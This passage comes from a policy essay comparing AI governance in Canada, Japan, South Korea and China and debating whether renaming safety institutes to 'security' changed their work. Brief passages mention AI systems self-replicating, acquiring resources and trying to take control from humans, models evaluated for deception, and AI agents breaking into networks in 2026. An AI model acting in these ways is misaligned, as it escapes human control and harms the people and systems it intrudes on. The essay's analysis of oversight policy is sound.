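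The programme awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). In February 2026 it added four projects under the British-led Alignment Project, each worth up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). These sums are useful to a university laboratory but give a government little knowledge of unreleased models. The institute also takes part in joint tests with foreign counterparts. Its first blog post, in July 2026, was about what evaluators should disclose.

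By then safety had returned to the centre of Canadian policy. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), published in June, opens its first set of measures by stating that Canada's ability to harness AI "begins with safety". The stated reason is economic. The government wants 60% of Canadian businesses to use AI to produce goods or services by 2034, up from only 12% in the year to mid-2025, but half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and people who distrust a technology are slow to buy it. Solomon's strategy therefore presented safety as a condition for growth, a year after he had presented warnings as an obstacle to it.

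The strategy promises C$50 million to expand the institute, partly for "transparent evaluations" of models. It names deepfakes, election misinformation and biased algorithms, which the British and American governments had dropped from their institutes' work. It also promises to protect vulnerable groups from algorithmic bias, but the actions listed under that promise concern privacy, online safety, elections and the government's own use of personal data, and none specifically addresses bias. For advanced AI, the strategy uses security language instead, promising to work with frontier companies against "cyber and national security threats".

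None of this yet requires developers to do anything. Solomon has proposed a Canadian Digital Safety Commission. Nichols (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, describes it as a regulator for privacy and social media. It could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. Solomon spoke of fines in the billions, but only companies with yearly revenue above about C$33 billion could face fines that large. The commission was still a proposal in September 2026, and its main tasks do not include testing AI models.

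In October Canada and Britain announced a closer partnership between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the British AI Security Institute. The UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists coordinated evaluations, possible staff exchanges and shared information on frontier risks. The difference between "safety" and "security" in the institutes' names evidently did not deter the two governments. On 3 December Solomon, who less than eighteen months earlier had been worried about too many warnings, told reporters that the world needed a global AI safety board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

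### Japan: promotion without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the country's first general AI law in May 2025. Its title, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development and Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, describes it accurately. The act creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and requires the government to write a basic plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with official measures, but the act sets no fine for those that refuse. If AI violates people's rights or interests, the government can investigate and give guidance or advice.

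In February 2024 a group of lawmakers from Japan's governing party outlined a stricter law to promote "responsible" AI, which would have placed duties on developers of the most powerful models. The government chose a lighter law and said it wanted Japan to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The wording and substance of Japan's policy therefore changed together, but before any rules had become binding. Japan had relied on voluntary guidelines until then, so the new law's weak power to investigate added slightly to its coverage of social harms.

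The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, belongs to a public agency for information technology and coordinates the work of several ministries. It began with a few dozen people, and the cabinet promised to strengthen it in its first AI basic plan, adopted in December 2025. The institute mainly publishes guides for companies. Its September 2024 guide to evaluating AI safety lists ten things to check, including toxic output, disinformation, fairness, privacy, robustness and security. Japanese officials therefore treat security as one part of safety, and the institute covers bias, which the British government ruled out as a focus for its own institute. But the guides are only advisory, and the institute cannot require developers to hand over models.

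Japan made its clearest commitment on loss of control on 9 November 2026, when it joined Canada, Britain, France and five other countries in signing the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The declaration lists "loss of control" among the risks of growing autonomy. Nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also signed. The companies promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The governments and companies agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. South Korea and China did not sign. The declaration gives the Japanese institute a reason to test for loss of control, but Japanese law does not compel any developer to cooperate.

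### South Korea: duties in force, penalties on hold

South Korea took the opposite course from Japan, at least on paper. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, both promotes industry and imposes legal duties. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), operators of "high-performance" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life, and report to the government on what they have done. Operators of "high-impact" AI, such as hiring and lending tools, need a plan to protect users, human oversight and records of their safety measures. They must also try to assess effects on fundamental rights.

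*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the duties for frontier AI a world first. South Korea is only the first country to impose such duties, since the European Union and California already had them. The EU's duties for the most capable models began five months earlier and start at a tenth of the computing power set in the Korean rules, so the Korean duties apply to fewer developers. The Korean act refers to risks in general and does not single out weapons or loss of control, so much depends on how the science ministry interprets it.

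Companies asked the ministry to suspend the duties before they took effect. It refused, but promised flexible enforcement (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law* (Yoo, 2026) reports a grace period of at least a year for both fines and fact-finding investigations, so neither will normally begin before 22 January 2027. Even then, the highest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. An operator that neglects the safety duties for high-performance AI can be fined only if it also ignores an order to correct the failure.

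IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the government deliberately neutralised the law. It quotes ministry documents that give the goal as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also points out that the National AI Committee, the main body overseeing the law, became the National AI Strategy Committee, and interprets the new name as a shift from oversight to economic growth.

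The criticism of the penalties is convincing, but the act does more than a moratorium would. A company that ignores it is already breaking the law, and customers, journalists and its own lawyers can point that out. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, tells companies to check that they comply before launching a product in Korea. A large firm that plans to stay in the market is likely to follow this advice. A small firm that sells hiring software only in Korea may well wait to see whether anybody inspects it.

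If a biased program ranks an accountant near the bottom of a list in Berlin in March 2027, the AI Act's duties for that program will not yet apply, because the EU delayed them. In Seoul, South Korea's own duties will have applied for over a year, but the authorities may have started enforcing them only two months earlier, or not yet.

The new name came with a change of priorities. Ha Jung-woo, who began running the strategy committee day to day in the summer of 2026, warned in August that the United States could again restrict exports of the best models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Nam (2026) reports in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* that Ha concluded Korea must keep building its own AI. Under Ha, the committee decided in November to amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차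 전체회의서 확정*. Defence and national security, which the Basic Act leaves out, will instead get separate legislation. Korean politicians have thus kept safety and security in different laws, whereas British ministers put frontier safety under a security label.

Some gaps have little to do with the grace period. At an event in Seoul on 16 November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear which companies bear which duties, and that the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning blame and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Break-ins by American companies' agents that summer had made this problem more immediate.

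South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside a state electronics research centre. It has more legal protection than its British and American counterparts because the Basic Act provides for such an institute and assigns it research and evaluation. A minister who wanted to remove "safety" from its purpose would need the National Assembly's approval, while the American commerce secretary made that change through a press release.

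### China: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the titles of the Food Safety Law and the Cybersecurity Law, and in the term for national security. Translators choose the English word from the context, which is harder to do with AI than with food. The British institute's old and new names would be identical in an ordinary Chinese translation, so a reporter would have had to explain what had changed. The Japanese and Korean words for safety are written with the same two characters, but both languages also have separate terms for security.

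Western readers commonly misread the English versions of Chinese AI documents in two ways. They may take "AI safety" as a promise about accidents and runaway systems when the Chinese text is about political stability, or they may see "AI security" and miss a passage on loss of control. They can avoid these mistakes only by checking which dangers the text describes.

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* gave more prominence to the risk of losing control of AI in the same months that American officials dropped the subject from their public statements. A national committee for cybersecurity standards published the framework in 2024 and issued version 2.0 in September 2025. The first version had already warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. The second made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles.

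The framework uses *shikong*, the Chinese term for "loss of control", to describe both AI systems that escape their operators and knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that gets into the wrong hands. The second risk is misuse, so a search for the term would exaggerate how much of the framework covers the first.

The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. China's binding rules deal mostly with the content AI systems show the public. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The measures also require steps against discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age and other traits, and prohibit content that threatens the state. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated material. An amendment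 to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to improve its monitoring of AI risks and its supervision of AI *anquan*, but does not itself require developers to test for loss of control.

On paper, China has firmer rules against some social harms than Canada or Japan, but its citizens might not experience them as protection. The officials who check a chatbot for ethnic discrimination also check that it follows the party's line, and a company with limited time will probably worry more about political compliance. The government also treats political criticism as a danger to *anquan* (safety or security), so rules against that danger can violate people's rights.

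Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for both developing AI and controlling it. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's leadership that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. By September 2026, Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, had contrasted President Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi's position. Xi's statements matter more than most politicians' because ministries and state laboratories plan their work around them, but they do not specify which tests a company such as DeepSeek should run or when it should stop a release.

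In 2025 the state-supported Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of frontier models that covered deception and self-replication. China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is a network of research bodies founded in February 2025. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development first.

### The four compared

| Country | Official emphasis | Is loss of control named? | Duties by December 2026 | Main work on safety |
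|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Growth in 2025; safety as a basis for growth in 2026 | In the institute's mandate and the November declaration | None specific to AI models | Research grants, joint tests |
| Japan | Promotion | In the November declaration | Cooperation with official measures, without fines | Guides to evaluation |
| South Korea | Promotion and strategy, with safety duties in law | Not specifically | Risk management for the largest systems, user protection for high-impact ones; fines on hold | A research institute with a basis in law |
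| China | Development and *anquan* | Yes, in non-binding guidance | Assessment, registration and labelling, mainly for public services | Checks before launch; research by state-backed laboratories |

The turn towards growth was fairly widespread in 2025, but the turn from safety to security was not. Solomon, the Japanese legislators and the Korean committee all put economic benefits first, but none of them told a safety institute to concentrate on hostile states and criminals, as the British and American ministers did. Canada adopted some security language in 2026 but kept its safety language.

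Language and coverage changed together most clearly in Canada, where a growth-minded minister took office after a bill lapsed, and new money for the institute arrived with a strategy that put safety first. But legal coverage has not returned there. In South Korea the two diverged, as the government adopted the language of strategy and competition while bringing into force the only general AI law among the four countries that includes duties for very large models.

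An institute that kept "safety" in its name does not necessarily do more safety work. The Canadian and Japanese institutes have broader remits than the British one, particularly on bias and misinformation. But the British institute, which now has "security" in its name, does more on misuse and loss of control because it has more money and access to unreleased frontier models. Canada's extra C$50 million should narrow the funding gap, but under its strategy, access to models depends on the companies' cooperation.

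## Does a change of words change what governments do?

Wording and coverage changed together in some countries and separately in others. Some observers think governments changed only the label. Others think the new wording reduced the work, and others that it made the work worse even where it continued. A fourth view is that elections, rivalry with China and lobbying changed both the wording and the work.

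### How much did the wording change?

Few researchers have measured the change. One of the most detailed studies of AI rhetoric, *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), covers company leaders rather than governments. Pérez-Urbina analysed 14 texts that prominent AI executives published between 2017 and 2025, marking sentences that showed excessive faith in technology, such as promises of utopia, and sentences that resisted it, then scoring each text by the difference. The leaders varied widely, but faith in technology generally increased after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and views became more polarised. Leaders often acknowledged a risk only to introduce a technological fix for it. The sample is small, and Pérez-Urbina declines to speculate about how such language affects society.

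*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) found that use of "safety" on OpenAI's website rose about fivefold in 2023 and 2024. Governments were also holding safety summits in those years, so we can't tell from the rise whether companies led governments or followed them.

For official texts, the closest study is Guo and Zhang's *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026). They collected policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and recorded which terms appeared within 15 words of each other. They ranked pairs of terms by how much more often they appeared together than chance would predict. The term most strongly associated with "safety" was "health" in the European texts and "robustness" in the American ones. In the Chinese texts, the term most strongly associated with *anquan* was "stability". This is good evidence that governments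 use one word for different things. But Guo and Zhang pooled the three years, so their results cannot show a change in 2025, and their American texts include the Biden order that Trump revoked.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) used language models to classify 883 documents from the AGORA archive by subject. The models' classifications differed mainly over whether a document belonged under "safety and security" or "national security", so a count of "security" documents would depend on which model sorted them. The "safety and security" category also combines the two terms, so it could not show a shift from one to the other.

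Counting a single word is more reliable. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) found that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not use the word "safety" once. Two years earlier, the G7's code of conduct for developers had covered tests for biological threats and self-replicating models. Kraus also shows that G7 texts from 2016 to 2018 were mostly about the benefits of AI. The strong emphasis on risk lasted only about two years, so comparing 2025 with 2023 measures a decline from a peak.

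Counting words in press reports can be misleading, because headlines may use the older word "safety" where officials used other terms. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said its new testing agreements would advance "AI security", but Axios headlined its report *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In September, TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) used "safety" for an agreement that Trump presented as about "super intelligence".

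### The case that only the label changed

Peter Kyle and Ian Hogarth defended the British renaming by saying that the institute's work would continue as before. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes a more cautious response from Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." Carson was demanding that the work continue, but others defend the renaming with claims about what happened. They argue that the staff and tests stayed, that "safety" had become a political liability, and that "security" attracted support that the old word no longer could.

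There is good evidence that the word "safety" became a political liability in the United States. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. In April 2025 Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, accused a non-profit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with censorship under Biden. Officials who wanted to keep testing models for knowledge of nerve agents therefore had good reason to call that work something else.

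The American institute also survived, though many had expected it not to. In February 2025, after reports of planned cuts, Meyer (2025) wrote in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the institute seemed "effectively done for". Fifteen months later, Axios noted that the renamed center had kept testing models, though people had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

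A smaller renaming fits the argument even better. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that helps NIST work out how to measure AI. In the same announcement, it increased work on misuse by restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

The premise about staff is weaker. In February 2025, when cuts were expected at NIST, Carson himself warned that losing "so many talented technical employees" would undermine American leadership (Axios, 2025). Staff continuity was better in Britain, but that does not make the argument true everywhere.

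There is also evidence that the American body's name and tasks changed together. Five days before Howard Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described an early draft of the press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The planned name still contained "safety", so the word was still usable in Washington. Lutnick then published a different name and a list of tasks that included resisting foreign regulation. This evidence depends on Axios having described the draft accurately.

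The British government found defence money for work on biological threats and AI agents, but the American center's budget stayed at $10 million a year. Canada promised C$50 million to an institute that still has "safety" in its name. In the United States, the new label probably helped the center gain tolerance more than funding.

The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database, says that the British name reflects a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. That fairly describes what the institute does now, but it is a poor account of the renaming, because Kyle narrowed the remit in February 2025. The entry also gives the wrong month for the change.

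### The case that words set mandates

The opposing argument runs as follows:

1. "Security" normally implies an attacker, so a harm without one looks like somebody else's job.
2. Ministers and managers write an office's remit to match its name.
3. Staff and money follow the remit.

On the day Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, objected in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) that the institute would now deal only with harms that have a "clear perpetrator". It compared this to ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe and worrying only about who is flying it. But the group also thought debating names was a waste of time, as long as the American institute kept studying both misuse and faults in the systems themselves.

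The premise about remits is most plausible for an office not established by law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that British ministers created their institute without legislation, and counts two changes to its mandate in 15 months. The mandate of such a body consists mostly of its name and a ministerial announcement. These matter less in South Korea, where an act of parliament sets out the institute's tasks.

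Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka see two competing visions in the United States, one of long-term risk reduction and public accountability and the other of speed and competitiveness. They think the new name commits the government to the second. They accept that security work is easier to measure, but think it may be narrow. In their view, safety implies a wider duty to prevent harm, including catastrophic harm that may be years away.

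Their main evidence is an analysis of 10,068 public comments on the planned AI Action Plan. Close to 94% of civil society respondents stressed safety, responsible AI and the public interest, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured acceleration. This suggests whose advice the government preferred, but not that the name changed what anyone did. The commenters are also not a random sample of the public. Carvão (2025) had reacted more mildly the day after the announcement, seeing a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and finding Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

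A less public document provides stronger evidence. In March 2025 NIST issued a new agreement for researchers working with the American institute. According to B&T, which cites a report in Wired, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It also removed a reference to tools for tracking misinformation. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. Researchers who read the new version would have known which proposals to avoid. The work changed along with the wording, even though the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute.

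Later events require revising the first premise. Governments took up loss of control again under security labels, in Prime Minister Burnham's principles and as "model control" in a report Trump requested. Britain did not return to bias in the same way, probably because it is less familiar to security officials. They know how to investigate an AI agent that breaks into a network, since it leaves a victim, an intrusion and a log, much as a human hacker would. They have nothing similar to work with when an AI system ranks job applicants unfairly.

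Bias can still get official attention when it affects intelligence agencies. One of the six groups in NIST's renamed consortium is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. It will work with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and flawed reasoning in language models. The stated goal is to make the models dependable for intelligence analysis, so the work will do little for job applicants harmed by biased models.

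Chinese offers a partial test, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) takes the British renaming as evidence that the two English words are not interchangeable, and proposes clearer terms for Chinese engineers, who must deal with accidents and attacks in the same car or medical device. Official Chinese guidance covers both misuse and systems that escape control despite the shared word, so separate words may help governments more with dividing up the work than with noticing the risks.

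### Had "safety" become too broad?

Some people who care about AI risks had a different objection to the word "safety", which was that its meaning had become too broad. Lin and colleagues trace how it expanded. From the mid-2000s, "AI safety" mostly meant keeping hypothetical superhuman systems beneficial. A well-known paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, then focused on accidents in machine learning and treated security as a related but distinct field. By 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* also used the term to cover cyberattacks and disinformation. The Center for AI Policy adds that for some people it had come to include emotional harm.

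A director with two dozen researchers cannot study everything that "safety" covers, and the word does not help the director choose between a biology laboratory and an audit of hiring software. "Security" is hardly more precise. A list of priorities does help, and a minister can write one under either name. Britain, for example, limited its 2023 summit to misuse and loss of control and still called it a safety summit.

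A better version of the objection is political. Because "safety" covered both nerve agents and diversity policy, opponents of diversity policy could attack the whole field. Kraus thinks the Trump administration may treat all talk of AI risk with suspicion even when only a small part of it is politically sensitive. A narrower name protects the uncontroversial work from that suspicion, but it means abandoning the rest.

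### The case that security language makes protection worse

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think that even the risks governments still talk about are being managed less well. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), starts from how engineers handle dangerous technology. Society first decides how much risk it will tolerate, then engineers turn that into a threshold and test whether a particular system, in a particular use, stays below it. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Under a common industrial standard, the most critical protective systems may fail at most once in every 10,000 times they are needed.

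Nobody has agreed on such numbers for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have therefore set their own limits, in terms as vague as "large-scale catastrophe", and have used a supposed arms race with China to justify accepting more risk. Developers have also replaced tests of a specific use with general tests of ability. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, whereas a model's score on puzzles shows little about whether it can safely select military targets. Companies keep their models secret and armed forces classify how they use them, so independent experts can check neither the models nor their military use.

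The evidence comes mostly from a close reading of company frameworks and military programmes. The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to develop ways of evaluating language models for defence. The task force ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", though the Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. Khlaaf and Myers West do not document an accident caused by the weaker standards. Classification could hide one, which is a reason to want more openness but does not prove harm.

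Their argument has a more serious gap on the question of wording. They blame the AI safety field itself for loosening terms such as "safety case", a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. Developers were doing this while governments still spoke of safety, so a return to the old vocabulary would not restore the engineering standards. They also treat harm from autonomous models as speculative, a view that the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have made outdated.

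The evidence for their warning about secrecy is mixed. The US center reportedly stopped publishing its evaluations a year after it was renamed, but the British institute still publishes under its new name. NIST's consortium was opaque from the beginning, when "Safety" was still in its name. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST had not released any records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments since 2024.

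Who runs AI policy may affect what governments do more than the words they use for it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the head of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards. If companies write the standards and an intelligence chief oversees them, outsiders could face both of the barriers that Khlaaf and Myers West describe.

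The belief that speed is itself a defence is the target of Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a technical lead will last, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that getting ahead makes a country safer despite the added risks. The article rejects all three:

- **The lead is short.** The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
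- **Rules need not slow companies down.** Clear ones reduce uncertainty, and environmental standards did not destroy the car industry.
- **The danger comes back.** Without oversight, abilities useful for propaganda or biological weapons spread to adversaries, and a race to build superhuman systems encourages developers to deploy ones they cannot control.

Later evidence supports the first reply, since the British institute found leading open models only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. But even a short lead can be valuable, which was the reason for early access for "trusted partners" in Trump's June 2026 order.

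The second reply is weaker, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation. One review that Abiri cites found that effects on competitiveness were generally small. That is a reason to think AI safety rules would do little harm to competitiveness, but not that they would speed up innovation. The strength of the third reply depends on the rule. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a weapon harder to build, whereas a duty to send test results to Washington does not by itself stop a foreign developer.

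Abiri also overstates the link between security talk and deregulation. Biden, too, insisted that America and not China must lead in AI, and he used a defence law to impose a reporting duty. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic cited Chinese competition in asking both for fewer barriers and for a government able to assess powerful models quickly. A year later, Trump's officials made Anthropic suspend a model with advanced cyber abilities. Talk of a race fairly consistently favours speed, but officials can use talk of security to justify either speed or restraint.

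### The case that outside events changed both

If elections and rivalry drove both wording and policy, the two could change together without either causing the other. Kraus names four pressures: the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing commercial success. Scott (2025), in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety*, stresses new leaders in Washington and Brussels. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes the Paris meeting as an adjustment to "post-election political realities". *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) attributes each renaming and each change of summit theme to a separate, independent cause. That doesn't explain why the changes all went in the same direction, and shared pressures like those Kraus describes are a more likely explanation than coincidence.

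France is Kraus's best example. In 2022 it proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, ChatGPT appeared and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former digital minister, warned that the costs of the Act could "kill Mistral". France changed its position before Trump's re-election and more than a year before it hosted the Paris summit.

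Lobbying may have shaped the American center too. Carvão and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI suggested turning the institute into a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the government. By June NIST was describing the renamed center as industry's main point of contact. The similarity may reflect OpenAI's influence, though other companies probably wanted the same thing.

Rivalry can also lead governments to loosen rules without changing their vocabulary. Abiri notes that Chinese regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept the content controls and security assessments. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence for rivalry as the motive is circumstantial, because China's internal debates are closed.

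| Date | Wording | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The US institute keeps "safety" in its name | Trump ends the federal reporting duty |
| February 2025 | Britain replaces "safety" with "security" | The same press release rules out a focus on bias |
| March 2025 | The US institute still has "safety" in its name | NIST drops fairness and misinformation from its research agreement |
| June 2025 | Lutnick removes "safety" | Misuse testing continues, with new tasks on foreign AI |
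| May 2026 | NIST's consortium loses "Safety" | NIST restarts its group on chemical and biological security |
| July 2026 | The EU's AI Act still refers to safety | The EU postpones its high-risk duties |
| September 2026 | The accord Trump signs says "safely" | Companies promise controls on unintended hacking |

The American center got its new name after the reporting duty and the work on fairness had ended, so the renaming cannot have ended them. The European case shows that a government can cut coverage without changing its safety language. In Britain, Kyle announced the new name and the cut together, so their timing doesn't show whether one led to the other.

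The order of events cannot show that the names were harmless. Axios reported that the American institute had been "bracing for changes" since Trump took office, and a manager who expects a word to fall out of favour may drop a project months before the announcement. A name can also have effects years later, when someone decides not to propose a study of bias to a security institute, a decision that leaves no public record. The best evidence of harm would be a budget request or research proposal that officials refused because it fell outside "security", and none of the critics discussed here cites one.

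Comparing countries helps only a little, because those that kept "safety" in their institutes' names differ from Britain and the United States in too many other ways for the name to explain much.

The incidents of July 2026 are the clearest case of an outside event raising coverage. Within about three months, the British and American governments both took new steps on loss of control. A year earlier, Kraus had warned that governments that neglected such risks might end up "scrambling to act under intense time pressure". American public opinion and the approaching elections probably added to the pressure, but neither government changed course because of a change in wording.

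The existing vocabulary seems to have influenced how the two governments responded. Britain already treated frontier AI as a security matter, so ministers turned to a cyber bill, and Trump gave the job to an intelligence chief. With a different label, either government might have chosen a product safety regulator, which would also have had reason to examine systems that harm people without an attacker.
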